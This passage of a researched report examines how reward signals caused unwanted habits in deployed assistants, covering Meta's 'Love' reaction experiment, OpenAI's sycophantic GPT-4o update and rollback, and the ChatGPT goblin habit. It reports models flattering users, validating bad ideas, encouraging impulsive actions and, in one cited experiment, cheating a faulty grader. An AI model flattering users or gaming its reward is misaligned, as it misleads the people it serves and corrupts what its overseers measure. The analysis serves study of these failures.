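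Later summaries tend to state the findings more firmly than the study did. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) keeps "in part" but says that the study "demonstrated" the link and that human judgements "systematically favor" agreeable answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text, lists sycophancy among the biases in preference data that training has "amplified into policy behavior". That fits the feedback results reasonably well, but answer and mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-N. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, complain that researchers have widely repeated the explanation without testing it further.

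Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence from this and other early work as "mostly observational". They say it is often unclear whether the reward, the optimization algorithm or both drive the increase. This criticism fits the reinforcement learning results, which come from watching individual runs. It applies less to the comparison between the two versions of the reward model, where the researchers changed the scoring and the selected answers changed with it.

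The study found that annotators somewhat favoured answers that matched users' views, that the reward model sometimes scored convincing falsehoods above the truth, and that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 using that model. It is still unknown how much of the released assistant's sycophancy came from human feedback, and the study did not examine whether the behaviour harmed anyone.

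### Later studies

As of December 2026, no company seems to have published a later study that tests the reward model behind a released assistant for sycophancy in this way. A short test could have gone unnoticed in one of the long reports that companies publish with new models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for flattery in 2025, but on public reward models. Anthropic studied the exploitation of reward model errors again in the auditing experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues later recreated, but the 52 errors were fictional.

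The closest match is a live experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Meta compared three versions of an assistant whose training differed only in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on the reward model that predicted "Love" reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

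Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, from a starting rate of about one message in a thousand. The assistant became more cheerful but began to say goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, and the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The researchers found the likely source in the reward model's training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction. People often use the reaction to close a conversation.

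Meta's experiment is better evidence than the Claude 2 study that a reward model can change what a deployed assistant writes. It included a version with zero weight, an ablation the Claude 2 study lacked, and real users saw the resulting habit. The researchers measured tone, helpfulness and safety, but did not report whether the more cheerful versions also agreed more often with users who were wrong.

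## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published two explanations, and in the second it pointed to the mixture of reward signals used in training. This is probably the best-known case of a developer linking a fault in its assistant to rewards, and it involved a product with about 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparison like Meta's, which included a version of the assistant trained without the suspect signal.

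### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In another example, from a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, a user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT said they might be closer to that than they realized.

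By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs up is short-term feedback because people give it soon after reading an answer. The man with the lemon-delivery plan might press it when ChatGPT calls his idea brilliant, months before he finds out what it costs him.

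OpenAI published a second, much more detailed post on 2 May. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Neither post reports how often any of this happened. The screenshots that spread online can't be used to estimate the rate, because people shared the most absurd ones and some users were deliberately trying to provoke such replies. OpenAI called the update "noticeably more sycophantic" and withdrew it even though doing so hurt its reputation somewhat, so there is little reason to doubt that sycophancy increased. But nobody outside the company knows how large the increase was.

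### How a new signal could loosen an old restraint

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

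OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was, but a simple model with two signals shows how such a failure could work. Suppose that training uses a weighted average of their scores:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

The reward gap for sycophancy is then the same weighted average of the two signals' gaps. If the primary signal scores sycophantic answers half a point lower than candid ones and the thumbs signal scores them one point higher, a thumbs weight of 0.1 gives a combined gap of −0.35, and a little training makes sycophancy rarer. At a weight of 0.4, the gap is +0.1 and training makes sycophancy more common. The sign changes when the thumbs signal has a third of the total weight, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

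Sycophancy could also have increased without any signal favouring it. Suppose 30% of the model's answers are sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. With β = 4, ideal training on the primary signal alone would reduce this to about 5%. If a second signal that scores sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers equally has half the weight, the same training would reduce it only to about 14%. Users would see the rate almost triple from one version to the next, even though reinforcement learning had reduced sycophancy in both.

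OpenAI's statement that the changes weakened a restraint on sycophancy is consistent with both explanations, though its remark about user feedback somewhat favors the first. The two explanations call for different fixes. If the first is right, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal rewards something it shouldn't, and the developer could correct or drop it. If the second is right, almost any new signal would have caused the same problem, and the developer needs to restore the primary signal's influence.

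In either case, the fault may lie in how the reward signals were combined. An auditor who examined the primary signal alone might correctly find nothing wrong with it. The thumbs signal might also predict user approval well, and OpenAI still finds it useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Static tests of each signal would therefore not have been enough to predict the trained model's behaviour without the weights used to combine them, which OpenAI has not published.

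### How firm the explanation is

OpenAI qualifies its claims throughout the central passage of the second post. It calls the passage an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It introduces its claim about the primary signal with "we believe", and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable responses, "likely amplifying" the shift. This reads like a hypothesis from people who knew the system well but had worked on the problem for less than a week. OpenAI does not seem to have published a final assessment.

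Retellings of OpenAI's account tend to drop its qualifications. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a generally careful summary by four former US government technologists, quotes OpenAI as saying that "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", but omits the preceding words, "we believe in aggregate". The brief also places the quotation directly after a sentence about thumbs data, so "these changes" seems to mean the thumbs signal, whereas in OpenAI's post the phrase refers to the whole set of changes. The brief then says that the system learned to optimize for whether an answer "immediately" pleases the customer, which is a plausible reading but more than OpenAI had established.

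The two posts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the first, OpenAI describes the ratings as something it ordinarily uses to teach its models. In the second, it says that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning. But a signal that had been part of training for a year would be less likely to have caused the sycophancy than one first used in the April update.

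An ablation would have shown whether the thumbs signal was necessary for the sycophancy. OpenAI could have repeated the training run without that signal and measured sycophancy in both models. If the problem remained, the cause was somewhere in the other changes. OpenAI may well have run such a test internally, but neither post mentions one. OpenAI could also score pairs of sycophantic and candid answers with every reward signal and report the gaps along with the old and new weights. This would take much less compute because it needs no training.

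OpenAI says that it usually tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and that the changes in this update had each looked beneficial on their own. But it had no release test for sycophancy, so each change could have increased sycophancy slightly without being noticed. These small increases could add up to a large one even if the changes didn't interact. For example, if 10% of answers are sycophantic and four changes each multiply the odds by 1.5, any one of them raises the rate to about 14%, which a tester could easily miss, but all four together raise it to 36%. Testing the existing single-change versions for sycophancy afterwards would have shown whether something like this had happened.

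### What the rollback shows

The rollback returned the same users to the earlier GPT-4o, whose answers OpenAI described as more balanced. This is good evidence that something in the April release caused the increase in sycophancy, rather than a change in what people were asking or a sudden rise in how many posted screenshots. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible.

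OpenAI's account does not clearly separate the effects of training from those of the instructions ChatGPT received. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the system message in use at launch had "unintended behavior effects". Georgetown Law quotes this remark alongside one from Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when incorporating user feedback. Jang's comment supports the explanation based on reward signals, while McLaughlin's suggests that some of the behaviour came from the system message, which an employee could rewrite in minutes.

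The second post does not list the launch system message among the causes and mentions the system prompt only as part of the emergency response on Sunday night. Training and the system message may both have contributed, because an instruction to match the user's mood, for example, could have a much stronger effect on a model that training had already made sycophantic. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by running the new model with the old system prompt and the old model with the new one. Without that comparison, the share of the problem due to any kind of reward is unknown.

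The rollback also left the training method in place. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. There is reason to think the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so, in which case the rollback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Release tests that measured approval

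OpenAI released the model trained on this faulty mixture of rewards after most of its pre-release checks looked good. The company ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users in that test seemed to like the new model.

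The A/B test result was not independent evidence that the model was good. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs up by flattering people, the same flattery would have raised its score on a test that counted thumbs up. The test may have accurately measured what people liked, but it could not distinguish answers that pleased users by helping them from answers that only pleased them.

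A/B testing can also add to the problem by acting as a second round of selection. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them down to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

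This resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers and users in place of the reward model. Suppose OpenAI tried five versions, and the correlation between a version's sycophancy and its popularity was 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the most popular version would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than the typical candidate. This would happen even if none of the training recipes included thumbs data. If a company repeated this with every update and built each new set of candidates from the last winner's recipe, its models could become much more sycophantic over time without any single reward signal being at fault.

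Some of the staff who tried the model before release, in hands-on sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it calls "the wrong call" in its second post.

The testers had no measurement to back them up, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already included a rule against sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users who want help doing harm, so a model that praises a bad business plan can pass them easily.

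OpenAI would not have had to build a sycophancy test from scratch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to publicly downloadable test sets. Georgetown Law also connects the release to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a reported cut in the time allowed for safety testing. Those may have mattered, but Georgetown Law does not show that they affected this update, and more time would not have helped much unless someone used it to test for sycophancy.

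The update did well with a sample of users and then drew many complaints, which is still odd. Flattery may be pleasant in a single answer but tiresome after two days, which would fit OpenAI's remark about how interactions "evolve over time". Alternatively, most people may have liked the update or not noticed it, and the complaints may have come from a vocal minority who follow AI closely. The ratings from that weekend might help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them. If the second is right, a bigger A/B test would have favoured the update even more clearly.

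### What employees told reporters

The two newspaper investigations add details, mostly from anonymous employees, that OpenAI's posts leave out. Their accounts match OpenAI's on the order of events but differ on several other points.

| Question | OpenAI's posts | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What counted in the update's favour? | Good evaluation results and positive signals from users | Users preferred its answers and returned more often (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, from four employees) |
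| What did testers object to? | Tone and style; sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | Over-the-top validation and eagerness to keep talking (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, partly from a member of the team) |
| What went wrong in training? | Several changes combined, on an "early assessment" | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, with no source given) |
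| What was the restored version like? | "More balanced" | Still sycophantic (both newspapers) |

The disagreement about the testers is the hardest to reconcile. The reporters say that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, judged that HH felt off. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which suggests a more specific warning than a vague feeling about style. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of formal testing, and the company does say it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The article doesn't say when the team created the channel or who read it. Anonymous recollections from several months later can't settle the matter, though internal messages would.

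The reporting on retention is better supported because part of it is on the record. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. The reporters write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because it sees them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. In its own post, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns".

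But the article describes retention as a way of judging finished versions, not as a reward during training. Critics often conflate the two when they claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximize engagement. Choosing the version that people return to most can also make a product more engaging, but only by selecting among models that have already been trained. Using retention as a training reward would optimize for it much more strongly, and neither newspaper reports that OpenAI did this.

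Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more bluntly than OpenAI does. They write that teams examined what went into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was the weight given to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI may have later confirmed its early assessment with further tests, or the article may retell that assessment in simpler terms. The article does not attribute the finding to anyone or describe how the teams reached it, so it adds little to the evidence.

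People involved in training told The Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions, then used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. Unlike a thumbs up, a choice between two answers gives the user an alternative to consider. But the person choosing also wrote the prompt, and someone who has just described their own business plan is a poor judge of whether an answer praises it too much. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that this arrangement would make sycophancy worse.

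To Vima does not say whether OpenAI fitted a reward model to these choices or which updates the choices affected. If the choices fed into the primary reward signal, that signal may have held sycophancy in check less well than OpenAI's post implies. This is speculation, but it would help explain the state of the earlier model.

OpenAI had returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Both newspapers describe it as sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed more than one update, writing on X that "the last couple of" them had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused sycophancy in a model released in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and reverting further would have lost those gains.

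OpenAI's published account explains at most the difference between the March and April versions. GPT-4o's sycophancy before the update and after the rollback needs another explanation, which might involve users' side-by-side choices, the example answers used in fine-tuning, or causes outside preference training. The account therefore doesn't support citing the thumbs signal as the reason GPT-4o was sycophantic throughout 2025.

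### Researchers' responses and the promised fixes

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the second post but wrote that including thumbs-up data at all "is risky, imo", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe took the post to mean that OpenAI had used a reward based on thumbs data for the first time. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, focused more on the release process. Adler was glad the company had said plainly that it ran no evaluations for sycophancy, and hoped it would now build an evaluation for every goal in its Model Spec.

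OpenAI's promised changes fit Adler's criticism better than Lowe's. In its second post, the company commits to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, treating behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. These are all ways to catch bad behaviour before release. The company does not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

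In the first post, OpenAI said it would refine its core training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy, and revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is reasonable if people tire of flattery, but it could also fail. Users were more likely to come back to HH, so a measure of satisfaction based on return visits might have favoured the same model. Some people also stayed attached to GPT-4o for months. In its retirement notice for the model, OpenAI (2026) says it had brought GPT-4o back after an earlier withdrawal because a group of paying users preferred it and asked for more time. They may have valued its warmth more than its agreement with their mistakes, but a satisfaction score would not distinguish between the two.

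In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Georgetown Law asked for the results of the update's internal tests, the threshold for release and the name of whoever approved the update. Some newspaper reporting is relevant to these questions, but none of it includes the numbers. A year later, OpenAI gave a much fuller account of the goblin habit.

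### Court filings and investigations

Lawsuits can force a company to disclose records, but the complaints that start them contain untested allegations. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and called sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". In support, the complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. This ratio describes ChatGPT's answers, many of which may have been correct, and can't show what OpenAI intended when it trained the model.

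According to PPC Land, the complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed" toward overly supportive answers. The PPC Land article calls sycophancy a designed feature, but the admission comes from the first post, where OpenAI described "unintended side effects" of trying to be useful and supportive. The admission supports the claim that the model was sycophantic but, if anything, counts against the claim that this was deliberate.

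Another complaint from the same month, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that the April update made GPT-4o even more sycophantic. One of its examples of the change is a conversation from 21 April, three days before the rollout began. Unless that user was in the A/B test, the answer came from an earlier version. The example would then be evidence about the March model and would fit reports that this model was already too agreeable.

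In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed internal documents from OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena's subjects include sycophancy and user engagement, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states filed separate suits in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it. No court has established those allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted. The most useful records for tracing the April behaviour would be the weight given to each reward signal in GG and HH, and any sycophancy tests that OpenAI ran on versions trained without the thumbs data.

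## OpenAI's account of the goblin habit

In late 2025, people began to notice that ChatGPT kept using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Some users found this charming and others irritating, but it was a much smaller problem than sycophancy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, attributes the habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It is probably the most detailed account any company has given of how a reward signal led to an unwanted habit in a released assistant, though Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions was better controlled.

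OpenAI published its account a few days after the public learned of the problem. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI had posted the instructions for Codex CLI, its coding agent, on GitHub that week. The instructions twice barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless the user's request clearly called for it.

### The first counts

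In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

These counts show that the habit had got through the release checks (the fourth link) and that users were encountering it (the first half of the fifth). They also make it unlikely that people had simply started noticing and sharing a few funny examples. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, provides some outside confirmation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, reports that Arena had plotted creature words across successive GPT models in its own traffic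 and concluded "It's true".

However, OpenAI published only relative changes. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions of goblins per 100,000 answers, or per 1,000. The company says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

### One personality wrote most of the goblins

Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by personality. A ChatGPT personality comes with its own system prompt. The one for "Nerdy" told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions, compared with the rate in all other responses, was therefore

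(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That rules out a trend affecting all answers equally, but the model could also have learned from the web that playful, nerdy people like to talk about goblins. A prompt asking for a playful nerd would then lead it to mention goblins, even if no reward had favoured them. OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explains the habit.

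Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. This counts against another explanation, that people who choose a nerdy personality ask more questions about fantasy games, because Nerdy's users presumably kept their interests when they lost the prompt. The drop is weak evidence about the reward's role, though, because withdrawing a system prompt doesn't undo any training.

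The concentration of these words under the Nerdy personality mostly supports the second link, since the model used them often enough under that prompt for training to reinforce them. This concentration also gave OpenAI a reason to suspect the part of training that taught the model to follow personality instructions.

### The reward audit

OpenAI's staff used Codex to compare answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. OpenAI reports that it scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

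This is direct evidence for the first link, and it comes from the reward signal used in training rather than a public substitute. The models wrote these answers during training, so it also supports the second link. Comparing answers to the same task rules out one alternative explanation, that fantasy tasks tend to get higher scores and their answers tend to contain more goblins.

The 76.2% figure is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that could give this percentage is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creatures. If each of 21 datasets were an independent coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. An audit of many reward signals could still turn up one such result by luck, but OpenAI suspected personality training before it looked. The percentage does not measure the size of the reward gap.

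The answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful. If so, the reward signal might have favoured the playfulness and not the goblins. Training could spread the word either way, as Hahm and colleagues found with a word that only accompanied good answers. The difference matters for the fix, because a reward for playfulness could lead the model to pick up a new tic once the goblins were gone. OpenAI could test which one the signal favoured by replacing the creature in each answer with a plain phrase and scoring the answer again.

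It is also debatable whether the individual scores were wrong. A goblin metaphor is a reasonable way to follow an instruction to be playful, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem is repetition across answers, which a reward signal can't detect when it scores one answer at a time. It can therefore score every answer sensibly and still teach an annoying habit.

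OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy signal came from a trained reward model or an AI judge. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* includes this guess and a later remark that Alexander seemed to have been right. But OpenAI confirmed only that a reward was involved. If the reward came from an AI judge, there may have been no such raters.

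### Older goblins

The Nerdy reward probably didn't introduce the words. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist reports finding "gremlin" in their own chat history, in a GPT-4o answer dated 23 November 2024, a year before OpenAI's first check. "Goblin" first appeared in that history on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. The blogger saw the words mainly in casual conversation and suspects that they came from Tumblr, where people have long called themselves gremlins and goblins. A commenter in the discussion thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* suggested that they came instead from engineers, who talk about "gremlins in the machine" when a system misbehaves.

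One person's chats can't establish how common the words were, and OpenAI allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. An earlier origin would still fit the theory well, because the model had to mention goblins before training could reinforce the habit. The reward signal might then explain why the mentions were so frequent, but not why they were about goblins in particular.

### Spread beyond the rewarded prompt

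OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in answers written without it. The company counted mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

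This is the evidence for the third link. The prompt's wording alone can't explain a rise during training, since it presumably stayed the same. The equal proportions suggest that the model learned a general tendency to use the words rather than a rule about when to use them. If the reward gap is constant, the formula for ideal training also predicts that a rare habit outside Nerdy would grow in proportion to the common one inside it.

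Another reward signal that acted on answers given without the prompt could have produced the same pattern. This is less likely because the Nerdy signal stood out in the audit, but only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule it out.

The figures from live traffic are harder to square with this account. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's own chart:

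| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Mentions under the Nerdy personality became about 40 times as common, while mentions under the default personality became only 1.6 times as common. The spread to ordinary users therefore looks much weaker in the released model than the training result alone would suggest, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. The two sets of figures don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI measured the equal rise during training, while the table compares two finished models that other training steps may have affected. Prompts asking for brisk or formal answers would also reduce mentions of goblins.

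Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using a different system prompt for each run. They then measured how often the trained models mentioned goblins under other prompts.

When the models were trained with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt. The goblin rate there was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. The smaller model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under the others, and the larger model in 60% and 51%. Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default persona underlying all the others, and that a habit spreads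 when training changes this default.

They also trained some models in two stages, first without any system prompt and then under one of three other prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate, second-stage prompt | Goblin rate, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage hardly changed the goblin rate under other prompts on its own, but raised it by more than 20 points when it followed the first stage. If ChatGPT's default persona already had a mild tendency to mention goblins, rewarding those mentions under the Nerdy prompt could likewise have increased them under other prompts much more than it would have in a model without that tendency.

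But supervised fine-tuning on examples that all mention goblins only crudely imitates what OpenAI did, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model on programming problems with a faulty grader. After learning to cheat under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, the model cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and 54% under one that told it not to cheat.

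### From one model's answers to the next model's training

OpenAI thinks that supervised fine-tuning then passed the habit on to later models. Its staff use some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as training examples for later models. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model is trained on more mentions of them and starts out mentioning them more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

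Imitation alone would not make a habit grow. If 2% of a model's answers mention goblins and a developer fine-tunes the next model on a random sample of all those answers, the new rate should be about 2%. The rate would grow only if some step in training favoured answers that mention goblins. Suppose the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers, and those that mention goblins are 1.5 times as likely to be kept as the others. The rate would rise from 2% to 3% in one round and to about 9% after four. Another round of reinforcement learning with the same reward could have a similar effect.

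Fine-tuning could also move a habit from one setting to another. If OpenAI trained on answers written under the Nerdy prompt but removed the prompt, it would have been teaching the default assistant to answer in the Nerdy style. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts with the answers.

GPT-5.5 is the main evidence for the fourth link, that the habit could persist. OpenAI never released this model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The habit therefore didn't depend on people selecting the personality. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may still have included the Nerdy reward. The goblins could have come from that reward, the recycled answers in the fine-tuning data, or both.

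Release checks didn't stop the goblins either. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed them immediately, but the model had already learned the habit. OpenAI added the instruction that people later found on GitHub.

### Why OpenAI could trace this habit

A text search can find every use of the word "goblin" in millions of answers, but finding sycophancy takes much more work because someone has to judge each answer. OpenAI still had to separate relevant mentions of frogs from verbal tics, but that is a fairly easy judgement.

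ChatGPT also labels each conversation with the personality the user has chosen. Because two-thirds of the goblin mentions turned up in one small group, OpenAI knew which part of training to examine. If the mentions had been spread evenly over all conversations, OpenAI could not have learned this from the counts. Sycophancy in the April 2025 update seems to have been spread more evenly, since OpenAI reported no group of users in which it was concentrated.

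The audit was possible because OpenAI had stored the answers from training and could look up the score from each reward signal separately. If it had kept only the combined score, one signal's higher scores for goblin answers might not have been visible. The same method could be used to study more than single words. For example, a developer could use an AI grader to label stored answers as sycophantic or candid and compare their scores. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but it has not published an audit of this kind for GPT-4o.

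The first check included the words because one researcher happened to have seen them. OpenAI says none of its usual evaluations or training metrics had pointed to the problem.

### The missing experiments

OpenAI did not publish an ablation. The most useful one would compare goblin rates across four short training runs: one with both the Nerdy reward and the recycled answers, one with only the reward, one with only the recycled answers, and one with neither. This would show how much each ingredient contributed and whether the habit needed both. The run with neither would also be the best way to check for an older source.

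The repairs can't replace this experiment, because OpenAI made them together. After retiring the personality, it removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. If a later model rarely mentions goblins, any of these changes could be the reason. The account includes no counts from a model trained after the repairs, so it doesn't show that they worked.

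A more targeted fix may be possible. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it has no system prompt. In the smaller model trained on goblins as a "helpful assistant", this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A developer might use a similar penalty to keep a playful personality from affecting users who haven't chosen it, though nobody has reported trying this on a commercial assistant's personality.

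Outsiders can't examine the Nerdy reward, the audited datasets or the fine-tuning examples. They can count goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but even that is difficult. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt, lasting about an hour, to get goblins out of five GPT models with short, single questions. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced one goblin in ten answers from each of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and none from the newer models.

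The author concluded that human feedback training probably did not produce the habit, since a habit learned that way should have shown up in such tests. OpenAI's explanation, published shortly afterwards, suggests this was wrong. The habit shows up in metaphors and in casual or playful conversation, so tests that ask for one-word answers can easily miss it. One commenter, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, reported goblins and tiny hats in every other reply.

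There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward made goblins more common, at least under the Nerdy prompt, but weaker evidence that it caused most of the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" the broader habit emerged through transfer from Nerdy training, and that wording seems about right.

### A misplaced penalty at Google

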